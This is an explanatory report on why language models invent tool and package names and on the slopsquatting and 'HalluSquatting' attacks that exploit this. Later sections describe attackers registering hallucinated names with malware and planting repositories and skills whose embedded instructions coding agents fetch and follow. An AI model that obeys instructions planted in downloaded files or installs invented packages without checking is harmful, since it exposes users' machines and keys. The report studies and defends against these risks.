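The developer begins by removing the definition from the prompt, giving the model the user's request and asking it to write the tool call. This takes about ten tries, each in a new conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier answers. Qi and colleagues, whose December 2026 study tested models on renamed tools, call this *closed-book elicitation*. The answers reveal the model's *interface expectation*, which is the set of tool and argument names it produces when it cannot see the real ones. The strength of the expectation is

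*S* = *n* / *K*

where *K* is the number of answers and *n* is the number that name the most frequent tool.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York, and the model calls `get_weather` in seven of ten answers, `fetch_weather` in two and `weather_lookup` in one. The strength is 0.7. It measures only how consistent the model is, so it would still be 0.7 if the real tool were called `station_report` and all ten calls were wrong.

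For argument names, the developer gives the model the tool's name but not its schema, and compares the names in each answer with the most common set. The overlap between two sets is the number of names they share divided by the number of distinct names across both. If six of ten answers use `location` and `units` and the other four use only `location`, the overlap is 1 for the six and ½ for the four, which averages 0.8.

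Ten answers give only a rough estimate. A model that writes `get_weather` 70% of the time could easily write it in five of the ten, or in nine. The rate also depends on the temperature, which Qi and colleagues set to 0.7.

The developer then puts the definition back and asks again.

| Without the definition | With the definition | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same wrong name | The right name | The model has a false expectation but follows the definition |
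| Mostly the same wrong name | The same wrong name | The expectation overrides the definition |
| Many different names | The right name | The model lacked the information and guessed |
| Many different names | Still a wrong name | The definition is unclear, or it never reached the model |

The same test works for flags, with the help text as the definition, and for packages, with search results from the registry. If the model already gets the name right from memory, the test cannot show whether it reads definitions. The developer can check this by renaming the tool in the definition and seeing whether the model uses the new name.

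### Renaming tools

Qi and colleagues measured the expectations of six open models on 300 requests from three public collections of tool-use tasks. The average strength ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for tools and from 0.57 to 0.71 for arguments.

They then gave each model a tool list under two conditions. In one, the correct tool matched the model's expectation. In the other, they replaced it with an equivalent tool that had a different name and a reworded description. The table shows how often the models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool. For the second condition, it compares the 20% of requests where the model's expectation was weakest with the 20% where it was strongest.

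| Model | Average strength | Errors when the tool matches | Errors after replacement, weakest fifth | Errors after replacement, strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 7.2–9.2% | 26.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.66 | 4.8–6.0% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 4.8–6.2% | 18.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 2.2–3.5% | 11.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.71 | 3.5–5.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
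| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.78 | 1.5–2.8% | 9.5% | 60.4% |

When the tool matched the expectation, the error rate was low however strong the expectation was. After the replacement, the error rate rose with each successive fifth of expectation strength in all six models. Renaming arguments had a similar but smaller effect. Invented argument names rose from 4.8–13.0% of calls in the weakest fifth to 22.0–50.5% in the strongest. Wrong argument values depended much less on the expectation, probably because a value usually has to come from the user's request.

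Even in the weakest fifth, replacing the tool roughly tripled or quadrupled the errors, so a conflict with the model's expectations probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Some of the new names may also have been less clear. In all three model families, the larger model had stronger expectations than the smaller one but made fewer errors after the replacement. Larger models apparently know more about how people name tools and are better at following a definition that departs from those conventions.

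Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in four recent strong models. They tested the models on about 1,000 requests with reasoning switched off, and varied one feature of the tool list at a time. The table again shows the share of requests for which the model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

| Model | Original list | Equivalent tool under a new name | Reworded description | Similar-looking tools added |
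|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

In one example, the user asks for the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar on January 1, 2022. The correct tool is renamed from `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup`, but its description stays the same. A model that still calls the old name has invented a tool. The list also contains `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, a real tool that returns the wrong day's rate, and a model might choose that instead. The published rates count both mistakes together, but they show that a familiar name can influence a model more than an accurate description.

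In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to name each tool from its description 32 times. They then renamed the tool to the answer with the most close variants among the rest. This cut the number of plausible but nonexistent tool names by 80%, while other kinds of error fell by only 19–24%.

Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds also chose more intuitive names by hand. The models' own names did better in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Clear names evidently help, but names the model tends to produce usually help a little more.

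Qi and colleagues also changed an expectation without changing the tool. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in the direction that separates requests with strong expectations from those with weak ones. The average strength of the expectations rose by 0.06. The error rate with the original tool list fell by 2.8 percentage points, but the average error rate over six versions of the list rose by 0.9 points. The effect is small and comes from one model, but it is consistent with the expectation itself helping with familiar tools and doing harm with unfamiliar ones.

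### Signs of the error inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Qi and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a tool list conflicted with the model's expectations. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, they were right 86–87% of the time about tool names and 77–79% about argument names.

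The probes also predicted errors. When the list conflicted with Llama's expectations, the model chose a wrong tool for 20% of the requests with the lowest probe scores and 81% of those with the highest.

A probe could get such results by learning something trivial, so the researchers ran several controls. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when they shuffled the labels, and to 51–53% when they removed the tool list from the prompt. They also gave some tools new names close to the ones the model expected, such as `retrieve_weather_data` in place of `fetch_weather_info`. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for the expected names, 0.41 for these paraphrases and 0.81 for unrelated names. The probe therefore responds partly to unfamiliar wording, but much more to a real conflict.

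Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to detect bad tool calls just after a model had written them, in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. Their classifier combines the model's activations at the start of the tool's name, in the arguments and at the closing bracket. They labelled a call as bad if its tool or arguments differed from a reference call, so the bad calls include wrong values and real but unsuitable tools as well as inventions.

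The table compares their method with running each request three times and checking whether the calls agree.

| Model | Share of calls that were bad | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of accepting every call | Bad calls the classifier caught | Bad calls that repetition caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
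| Qwen 7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen, accepting every call would have been more accurate than using the classifier, and two thirds of the classifier's alarms were false. Healy and colleagues write that their method catches more bad calls than repetition for every model. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen, because the figures they compare for the other two models also count correct calls that the classifier accepted. Their method's advantage is speed, since it needs no extra runs.

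Almost all of the calls that repetition flagged were bad, but it missed between a fifth and just over half of the bad calls. Presumably the model made the same mistake every time in the calls that were missed. If so, repetition catches guesses well but often misses mistakes that come from strong expectations.

### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes of invented names, and the two-step test should come out differently for each.

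| Explanation | What the test should show | Where errors should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the name and guesses | The answers vary, and the definition corrects them | Rare, new and private names |
| A learned expectation overrides the definition | The answers agree, and the error survives the definition | Tools with unexpected names |
| The model applies a naming convention too widely | The answers follow the convention, even for a tool the model has never seen | Tools that break the convention |
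| The model copies an error from its training text | The answers agree, and the same name appears in older public text | Names that people often get wrong |
| Training rewarded answers over admissions of ignorance | The model gives a name even when its answers vary, but does so less often if declining earns credit | Any name the model is unsure of |

More than one of these causes can contribute to the same error. For example, a model may guess because training rewarded guessing, and use a naming convention to choose the guess.

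Missing knowledge explains many invented names. Models recall common functions much better than rare ones, and giving them documentation made their flags for obscure security tools much more accurate. Missing knowledge may also explain why models go along with requests for fictional software more often in some programming languages than in others. Dasu and colleagues found that the five largest models they tested went along with 87% of requests for fictional npm packages but only 15% of those for fictional Java functions and classes. npm holds about 4.2 million names, so a package that a model has never encountered may well exist.

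*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) argues that a lack of knowledge does not fully explain why models invent package names. In its main example, someone asks Llama 3.1 8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. The model lists real packages, such as `cffi` and `iris`, along with `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist in Python. The paper concludes that the model knows some valid names but cannot reliably separate them from plausible invented ones. However, a model that knew a few packages and guessed the rest would produce the same list. Also, `ecmwfr` is the name of a real package for the language R.

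Missing knowledge explains the results from Rust less well. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models on 2,794 tasks and found similar rates of invented packages whatever the model's family or size. If missing knowledge were the only cause, the larger models should have done clearly better. Many of the errors followed recurring patterns, such as treating modules of Rust's standard library as separate packages, which is an easy mistake because both look the same in code.

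Other errors come from overapplying a naming convention, as when CodeLlama wrote `getReact` for a function called `willReact`. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found a similar pattern in Go, where package names are often GitHub addresses. The small models it tested usually wrote addresses in the right form, but more than half of the GitHub addresses did not exist. One model gave the package name as "your package name", which it had probably learned from a template.

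Copying could explain why different models invent the same names. Churilov compared the names invented by each pair of models. On average, both models had invented 22% of the names in their combined lists. The share was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company but shared only 18%. Churilov suggests that models learn some of these names from tutorials that refer to a package by its module name and produce others by extending a naming convention, but his data can't distinguish between these two causes.

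An invented name can spread by copying, as the package name `react-codeshift` did. According to Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, a language model blended the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The invented name appeared in instruction files for AI agents that somebody uploaded to GitHub in October 2025. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained it, and Eriksen traced all of them to that one upload, which suggests that people copied the name rather than models inventing it repeatedly. A model later trained on those pages could repeat the name without inventing anything.

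### Why a model guesses at all

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer the most general account. They start with a model that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training. Such a model can also sort valid statements from invalid ones, if researchers count every statement to which it gives a high enough probability as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that poor sorting implies errors in writing:

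share of errors when writing ≳ 2 × share of errors when sorting

The bound holds if invalid statements greatly outnumber valid ones and the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. It is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. The model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the fraction of them that appeared only once in training, so if 20% of the birthdays appeared once, it should get at least about 20% wrong.

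Many names are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays. Nothing about an obscure tool determines whether its flag is `--silence` or `--silent`, and its manual may be the only text that gives the correct name. But most names follow some pattern, so the birthday result does not directly predict how often a model will invent flags. It also does not cover cases where the correct name is in the prompt.

Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and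 deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than the zero for declining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested part of this idea by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The paper's datasets included maths problems but no tool calls, so the result supports the general explanation more than its application to invented names.

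Gao and colleagues point to a related gap in fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good answers. The examples don't explicitly show what the model must not write, such as calls to functions that do not exist.

Guessing can be sensible for an agent, because running `ls --sort-by-date` and reading the error takes one step, the same as opening the help text. Training that rewards only the finished task doesn't favor reading the help text over guessing. The habit becomes harmful when a wrong guess fails without an error message.

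### Do models have a false picture of the tool?

To have confabulated an interface, a model would need a stable but false picture of the whole tool, not just a habit of writing one wrong name.

Some inventions do look like this. Certain package names appeared in all ten repeats of a prompt, and others appeared in the answers of all five models that Churilov tested. Models also invent flags that follow convention, such as a long form for a program that has only short ones. In the instruction files, the model gave `react-codeshift` a `--transform` option and matching script paths, such as `react-codeshift/transforms/rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js`. Eriksen notes that these paths resemble those of real tools of this kind.

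Many other invented names are not stable. In the 2024 study of packages, most of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, and many did not recur when the researchers repeated the prompt. An average expectation strength of 0.7 means that models name some other tool in three answers out of ten, on average.

Even when a model invents the same name consistently, it may have no internal representation of the thing named. In a request about updating old code, `codeshift` may just be a likely continuation after the word "react". *When Names Disappear* (2025) shows how much models can depend on such cues. It tested whether models could predict the output of programs from public coding tests when the inputs were changed. The models sometimes gave the output for the original input, which they had apparently memorized. This happened much less often, and in many cases not at all, when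 the meaningful names in the code were replaced.

The renaming experiments are consistent with both readings. Their requests came from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training. If so, a model that wrote `currency_conversion.get_rate` may have remembered a real definition rather than imagined one. Lee and colleagues took their measure of consistency from a method for detecting whether a model has memorized its test data. The argument sets could also have come from the user's request, which the models could see. A request that mentions a city and a date suggests `city` and `date` as arguments for almost any tool.

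The evidence supports the claim that models have stable expectations about individual names and small sets of arguments, and that these expectations can override a correct definition. It has not shown that the expectations form a connected picture of each tool. Such a picture would also come from patterns in the training text, so the two explanations are worth distinguishing only where they predict different behaviour.

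### Tests that would separate the two readings

The most direct test is to ask a model about the same nonexistent tool in different ways. In separate conversations, researchers could ask it to list the options of `quick-photo-shrinker`, to write a command that keeps a photo's proportions, and to say whether the option `--keep-aspect` exists. The model should give the same options each time if it represents the tool internally, but the options should change with the wording of the question if it is only continuing familiar phrases.

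This test needs a control, because general naming conventions could also produce consistent answers. Researchers could ask the same questions about a photo tool with a meaningless name, such as `zorvik`. If the model gives `zorvik` the same options, they come from the task and those conventions, not from a specific idea of `quick-photo-shrinker`.

Researchers could look for evidence in the plans an agent makes before it writes any names. Suppose a user wants the temperature in Celsius, but the real weather tool returns only Fahrenheit. Researchers could tell the agent that a weather tool exists, withhold its definition, and ask for a plan in plain words. If the agent consistently leaves out the conversion and later writes an invented `units` argument, it probably assumed from the start that the tool could return Celsius. If its plans include the conversion about equally often whether or not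 it later writes the argument, the argument is more likely to be a habit of phrasing that arises when the agent writes the call.

While a model writes a call to one unfamiliar tool, researchers could also replace some of its activations with those from a call to another. If one replacement changes the predicted function, arguments and result in mutually consistent ways, the model probably stores the three together. If each has to be changed separately, the model more likely has a collection of independent habits. Existing probes cannot distinguish these possibilities because they detect that a tool list conflicts with the model's expectations, but not what those expectations are.

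## Judging the risk that attackers register invented package names

An attacker can exploit an invented package name without knowing why models invent it, as long as models keep writing it and nobody has registered it. In slopsquatting, the attacker publishes malware under that name and waits for people or agents to install it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a confirmed victim of such an attack. But someone has published malware under at least one invented name, and a harmless test package under an invented name drew thousands of downloads.

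### What has to go wrong

Slopsquatting does harm only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A model writes the invented name in answer to ordinary requests.
2. The name is free, and the registry accepts it.
3. An attacker registers it before a researcher or an honest developer does, and the malware stays online.
4. A person or an agent installs the package.
5. The malicious code runs on a machine that holds something worth stealing, such as passwords or access keys.

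The attacker's part is easy and inexpensive. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. His test of five models cost about $1,160. The last two conditions depend mostly on how the victim works and what the agent is allowed to do without asking.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. In *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, Nesbitt (2025) recalls discussing with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation how a registry's records of failed lookups would show which nonexistent packages people try to install. Nesbitt said that the attack needed a good name, and Larson combined "slop", a term for careless AI output, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon, and it caught on. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already described the attack in 2023.

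Two earlier attacks also rely on package names:

| | Typosquatting | Dependency confusion | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A person mistypes a name | The installer looks in the wrong registry | A model invents a name |
| The attacker's package | Has almost the same name as a popular package | Has the same name as a company's private package | Has a name that may resemble no existing package |

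In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives a typosquatting example from 2017, when an attacker published `crossenv` to catch people looking for the popular `cross-env`. Dependency confusion became widely known in 2021, when the researcher Alex Birsan used it to get his code into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft. A company's installer may search both a private registry and a public one, and some install whichever package has the higher version number. Birsan published public packages with the same names as the companies' private packages and gave them very high version numbers.

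The three attacks can overlap. Many of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented look like typing errors. A model could also write the name of a company's private package, perhaps because its training data included leaked code. Nesbitt warns that an attacker who registered such a name publicly could reach developers at that company. He calls this speculative and knew of no case.

### What the known cases prove

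Three packages come up in most accounts of slopsquatting.

| Package | Did a model invent the name? | Downloads | Was the package malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | Over 30,000 in three months | No |
| `react-codeshift` | Yes | 1–4 a day after the first day | No |
| `unused-imports` | Nobody has shown this | 233 a week in early February 2026 | Yes, though its author says it was research |

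In early 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending the Python package `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. The real tool comes with `huggingface_hub`. He published an empty package under the invented name to see who would install it. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

This is the best evidence that an invented name can attract a large number of installations. But the downloads do not show how many people or agents were following a model's advice. Some may have followed Alibaba's instructions, and others may have guessed the name from the real tool's command, which was also called `huggingface-cli`.

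`react-codeshift` has a clearer origin but far less traffic. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14, 2026, after finding it in instruction files for AI agents. Scanners and mirror sites usually download a new package 60–100 times on its first day and then stop. `react-codeshift` had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days.

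Eriksen attributes those 12 to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent ran the command or a person copied it. The figure of 237 repositories also overstates how widely the name had spread. About 100 were direct copies of the original project, one user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and none of them was a major project.

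The third package, `unused-imports`, did contain malware, and its name resembles the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Durnas imagines an AI assistant offering the shorter name but concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended. People could easily make the same mistake. ESLint, which the real package extends, has long let users omit `eslint-plugin-` when listing a plugin in their settings, and many developers therefore know the package by its short name.

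### Did PhantomRaven use invented names?

The package `unused-imports` belonged to PhantomRaven, a campaign that began on npm in August 2025. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* counted 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages looked harmless on npm because they fetched their malicious code from an outside server during installation.

Koi Security wrote that PhantomRaven's package names exploited model hallucinations, and that it had found victims who installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. Its report includes no test in which a model produced any of the names, and no record of such a recommendation.

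Many of the names have a simpler explanation than invention by a model. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described the names as imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, without mentioning models. One package had a version numbered 99.0.0, which is typical of dependency confusion.

Misal and Raj (2026, *The Return of PhantomRaven*) found 88 later packages and also mentioned slopsquatting. But many of their examples are real package names with the prefix missing, and they describe one group as relying on developers to leave it out. Other packages imitated a company's private ones.

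Researchers could settle whether models invent PhantomRaven's package names by giving models ordinary requests and counting how often those names appear in the answers, compared with similar names that were not part of the campaign. None of the three reports describes such a test, so PhantomRaven is not yet a confirmed case of slopsquatting. Models may well produce some of the names, though, since a model can drop a prefix as easily as a person can.

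The campaign's motive is disputed. Misal and Raj objected that it collected far more information than security research needs, and that nothing in the packages identified them as an experiment. In March 2026, its author told them that it was security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj then softened their wording and noted that the code did not appear to have taken any passwords or keys.

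A campaign in August 2026 was more plainly criminal. Somebody published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, according to Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026). The packages installed one program for controlling the victim's computer remotely and another for stealing data. The article links the campaign to AI hallucinations because the package names sound plausible, but plausible names can also fool people.

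The closest report of an attack through an agent is in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. An attacker had registered the invented name and filled the package with malware. Softjourn requires a manual check of any package that an AI suggests, and the engineer found that the project was a few days old with almost no downloads and did not install it. The account is second-hand.

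### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov measured this partly by accident. On April 29, 2026, he privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket his list of package names that all five models had invented. The next day he mistakenly published the list in his public code repository, where it remained until November 7. Most of the other invented names never became public, so he could compare the two groups.

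| Group | Names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| On the published list | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| Total | 2,282 | 25 (1.1%) |

All five models had invented every published name, so the two groups differ in more than publication. For a fairer comparison, Churilov matched the published names with similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones.

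The study was small. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publishing the list raised the registration rate from 1% to at least about 10.5%, so Churilov could easily have missed a doubling. The list may also have reached few people. An archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a popular website published such a list.

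Most of the 25 registrations are hard to interpret. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and its publisher said it was reserving the name. The only registered package from the published list was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22. Their publishers may have been attackers, researchers or developers who liked the name, since invented names often sound like reasonable software names. Among the unpublished names, half the registrations came within 89 days of April 30.

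### A rough estimate of the exposure

These figures allow a rough calculation of how often an agent would install malware under an invented name:

risk per task = *P*(invented name) × *P*(malware under that name) × *P*(installation) × *P*(harm)

Each factor assumes that the previous condition has been met.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains an invented name | 2.7% | Measured: the average of Churilov's five models |
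| Someone has registered the name with malware | 0.04–1.0% | Low end measured: 1 of 2,282 names. High end assumed: all 22 uninspected packages are malicious too |
| The agent installs it | 50% | Assumed |
| The malware does harm | 100% | Assumed, as the worst case |

The result is between about 6 and 130 harmful installations per million coding tasks. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 such tasks a year could expect one about every 17 years at the low end, or just over one a year at the high end. The true rate is probably nearer the low end, because most new packages are not malware. But the low end is based on a single malicious package, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Inspecting the other 22 packages would narrow the range more than measuring again how often models invent names.

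Several of the choices probably make the estimate too high. It assumes that malware stays online, although npm removed the one known example. The 2.7% comes from models that could not look anything up, and it may also depend on the prompts. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models 189 realistic Python programming tasks and found that modern coding models almost never invented a package.

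The estimate treats all invented names as equally common, so it could be far too low if attackers chose the more common ones. The names that all five models invented appeared an average of 26 times each in Churilov's 199,840 answers, about nine times as often as the average invented name. On the same assumptions, a single malicious package under such a name would add about 65 harmful installations per million tasks, more than ten times the low estimate.

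### What registries do about such names

Registries block some names in advance. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. According to *New package moniker rules*, npm rejects a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. Nobody can register `reactnative`, for example, because `react-native` exists. On npm, an organization can also own a prefix such as `@ember/`, which prevents outsiders from publishing under it.

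These rules offer little protection against slopsquatting. A name such as `react-codeshift` is not close enough to any existing package name to trigger a similarity check. Five of the npm names invented by all five models in Churilov's study are only one character away from a real package, yet Socket judged in its review that an outsider could register them.

For everything else, registries mostly rely on removing malware after someone publishes it. According to Misal and Raj, npm removed PhantomRaven's first 21 packages in August 2025, but the attacker published more than 80 others over the next two months. In March 2026, 81 of the 88 packages from the later waves were still available.

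Models can keep suggesting a package after its removal. Churilov found at least 23 names in the models' answers that had once belonged to malware. The models may have learned some of these names from real packages rather than invented them. In 13 cases, npm had replaced the malware with a placeholder, which keeps the name occupied, so following the models' suggestions is not dangerous while the placeholder remains. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and have no placeholders.

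Registries could use their records of failed installations to find the names most worth blocking. Nesbitt has heard people call these records "toxic waste" because they would be just as useful to an attacker. Outsiders can also have trouble reporting names. When Churilov tried to send npm his list, its security mailbox no longer accepted external reports.

### Repositories and other resources

Agents also fetch code from GitHub, where a project's address contains both the owner's name and the project's name. Users tend to remember only the project's name. Someone may ask an agent to download `librepods` without knowing that it belongs to `kavishdevar`, so the agent has to find or guess the owner. If it guesses wrong and an attacker controls the guessed address, the agent downloads the attacker's files.

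Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this attack *HalluSquatting*. They asked six models for the addresses of popular projects and found that the models got the owner wrong for 92% of recent trending repositories. Such projects may be too new for a model to have learned, and the owner's name is often unrelated to the project's. An attacker can use only some of the wrong addresses, because others name an existing account.

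The researchers then tested six coding products with resources they had planted themselves. The products fetched the planted resource in 7 to 20 of 20 trials, depending on the product and model, and in 89 of 160 trials (56%) across all eight combinations. The researchers also asked general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw to install add-ons called skills, and these assistants fetched the planted skills in 8 to 10 of 10 trials.

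Here the attack works partly through the agent, which may carry out plain-language instructions that downloaded files can contain. The coding products fetched the resource and followed its instructions in 20–65% of trials.

These rates are much higher than any estimate for packages, but the researchers chose this situation because models do badly in it. The paper's main case for testing attacks is a single repository, so other projects may give different results. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, called the technique "a scalable infection vector". The trials are more direct evidence that the technique can cause infections than that it scales, which the researchers inferred from the popularity of the projects.

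Sometimes the wrong name comes from the documentation rather than the model. The command `npx` downloads an npm package and runs it. If a tool's command has a different name from its package, `npx` may look for a package that does not exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for a database tool and getting an error because nobody had registered the package name they gave.

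Aikido has since claimed 128 such names, which it found in published instructions and scripts. Together they had 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026, and three names accounted for 79% of those downloads. Some of this traffic came from scanners, but most was far above the usual level. SafeDep reports that npm rejected an earlier warning about the same weakness as "consistent with documented expectations".

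In August 2026, researchers also found unclaimed package names in `llms.txt` files, which companies publish to tell language models about their products. An agent that copies a wrong name from one of these files has not invented it, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully would be more likely to copy it. Only the company can correct the file, but it could also register the name itself.

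### Is the threat inflated?

There are good reasons to think the risk is overstated. No confirmed victim is known, and Hillah and colleagues call slopsquatting "a tail-risk problem, not a mean-case one". Companies that sell protection against malicious packages have published many of the best-known cases, and retellings tend to make them more dramatic. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that `react-codeshift` spread to 237 repositories within weeks of Eriksen registering it, but by his own account the name was already in those repositories. Churchill's August 2026 headline applies the 2024 average, which came mostly from small open models, to AI in general.

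The absence of reported victims is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it looks. Someone who finds malware on a computer may be able to identify the package it came from, but will rarely know whether a model first suggested the name. Finding out would require a record of the conversation or of the agent's actions.

Durnas and others argue that the danger is growing because agents increasingly install packages without asking. A person who sees an unfamiliar name can look up its publisher, as the engineer at Softjourn did. But asking for permission offers limited protection if people approve nearly everything, as users of Claude Code do.

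The alarming accounts exaggerate the harm so far, but greater autonomy could increase it. The estimate above is based on agents installing half the packages they name, so installing all of them would only double the risk per task. The total risk would rise further as agents took on more tasks. Attackers could increase the risk much faster, since one malicious package under a common invented name would raise the low estimate more than tenfold, even if the models didn't change.

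## Making the model invent fewer names

Developers can reduce invented names by showing the model the real names, preventing it from writing any others, retraining it, or redesigning the tool around the names it tends to produce. The table gives one measured result for each approach, but the tests used different models and tasks, so the figures cannot be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | A measured result | Main cost |
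|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | Invented packages fell from 29.7% to 18.1% on average in eight small models | A poor search can mislead the model |
| Masking invalid names | Invented packages fell to zero after `pip install` in five small models | A real but wrong name can take the place of an invented one |
| Retraining | Invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in one small model | The model can lose other abilities, or do worse with renamed tools |
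| Changing the interface | Plausible but nonexistent tool names fell by 80% in four small models | Models differ in the names they expect |

### Showing the model the documentation

The documentation for every package and function would not fit into a prompt, so a program has to find the relevant part. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the program converts each entry in the documentation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's request, then adds the entries whose lists are closest to the request's list to the prompt.

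The 2024 package study tested this with the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. A language model wrote questions that each package could help with, and the program added the five closest matches to each prompt. The share of invented packages fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama 7B, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B.

Retrieval helps most with names that the model can't produce correctly on its own. Open models got over three times as many commands for Kali Linux tools exactly right when the prompt included the manual. In CloudAPIBench, Jain and colleagues' test of calls to cloud services, adding documentation to the tasks raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rare functions from 38.6% to 47.9%. But for common functions, a poor search lowered the share of valid calls by as much as 39 percentage points. The models could already call these functions correctly, and the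 search returned documentation for other functions.

Jain and colleagues therefore retrieved documentation only when the model seemed to need it. The model first writes the call from memory. If the function is missing from an index of real functions, or if the model gave its own answer a low probability, the program retrieves the documentation and the model tries again. This raised GPT-4o's overall share of valid calls by 8.2 percentage points. The index check can miss real functions that are wrong for the task, and the probability check can miss invented names that the model is confident about.

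Search quality probably also explains why searching a package registry backfired in JavaScript when Djire and colleagues tried it. Registry search lowered the average share of invented packages by 11 percentage points in Python, 23 in Ruby and 25 in Rust. In their detailed results for these three languages, only Mistral 7B in Rust got worse, with its rate rising from 18.6% to 20.8%, although they write that no model did. They tested all four languages with the same models and the same number of search results, so a developer cannot assume that retrieval will work for one registry because it worked for another.

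### Ranking methods that leave the model unchanged

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval with six other methods that require no training. In *self-refinement*, the model checks its own list of packages and revises it up to five times. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely next token. The other four also change how the model picks tokens:

- **Nudging** lets another model supply the next token when the main one is unsure.
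- **Contrastive decoding** favours tokens that a stronger predictor finds much more likely than a weaker one does.
- **DoLa** compares predictions from the early and late layers of a single model, on the theory that the late layers contain more factual knowledge.
- **Active layer-contrastive decoding** does the same, but only at selected tokens.

The table shows the share of invented packages, averaged over all 32 combinations of eight models and four languages. In the last column, the prompts told the model to install and use a fictional package.

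| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a fictional package |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-refinement | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| No defence | 29.7% | 73.2% |
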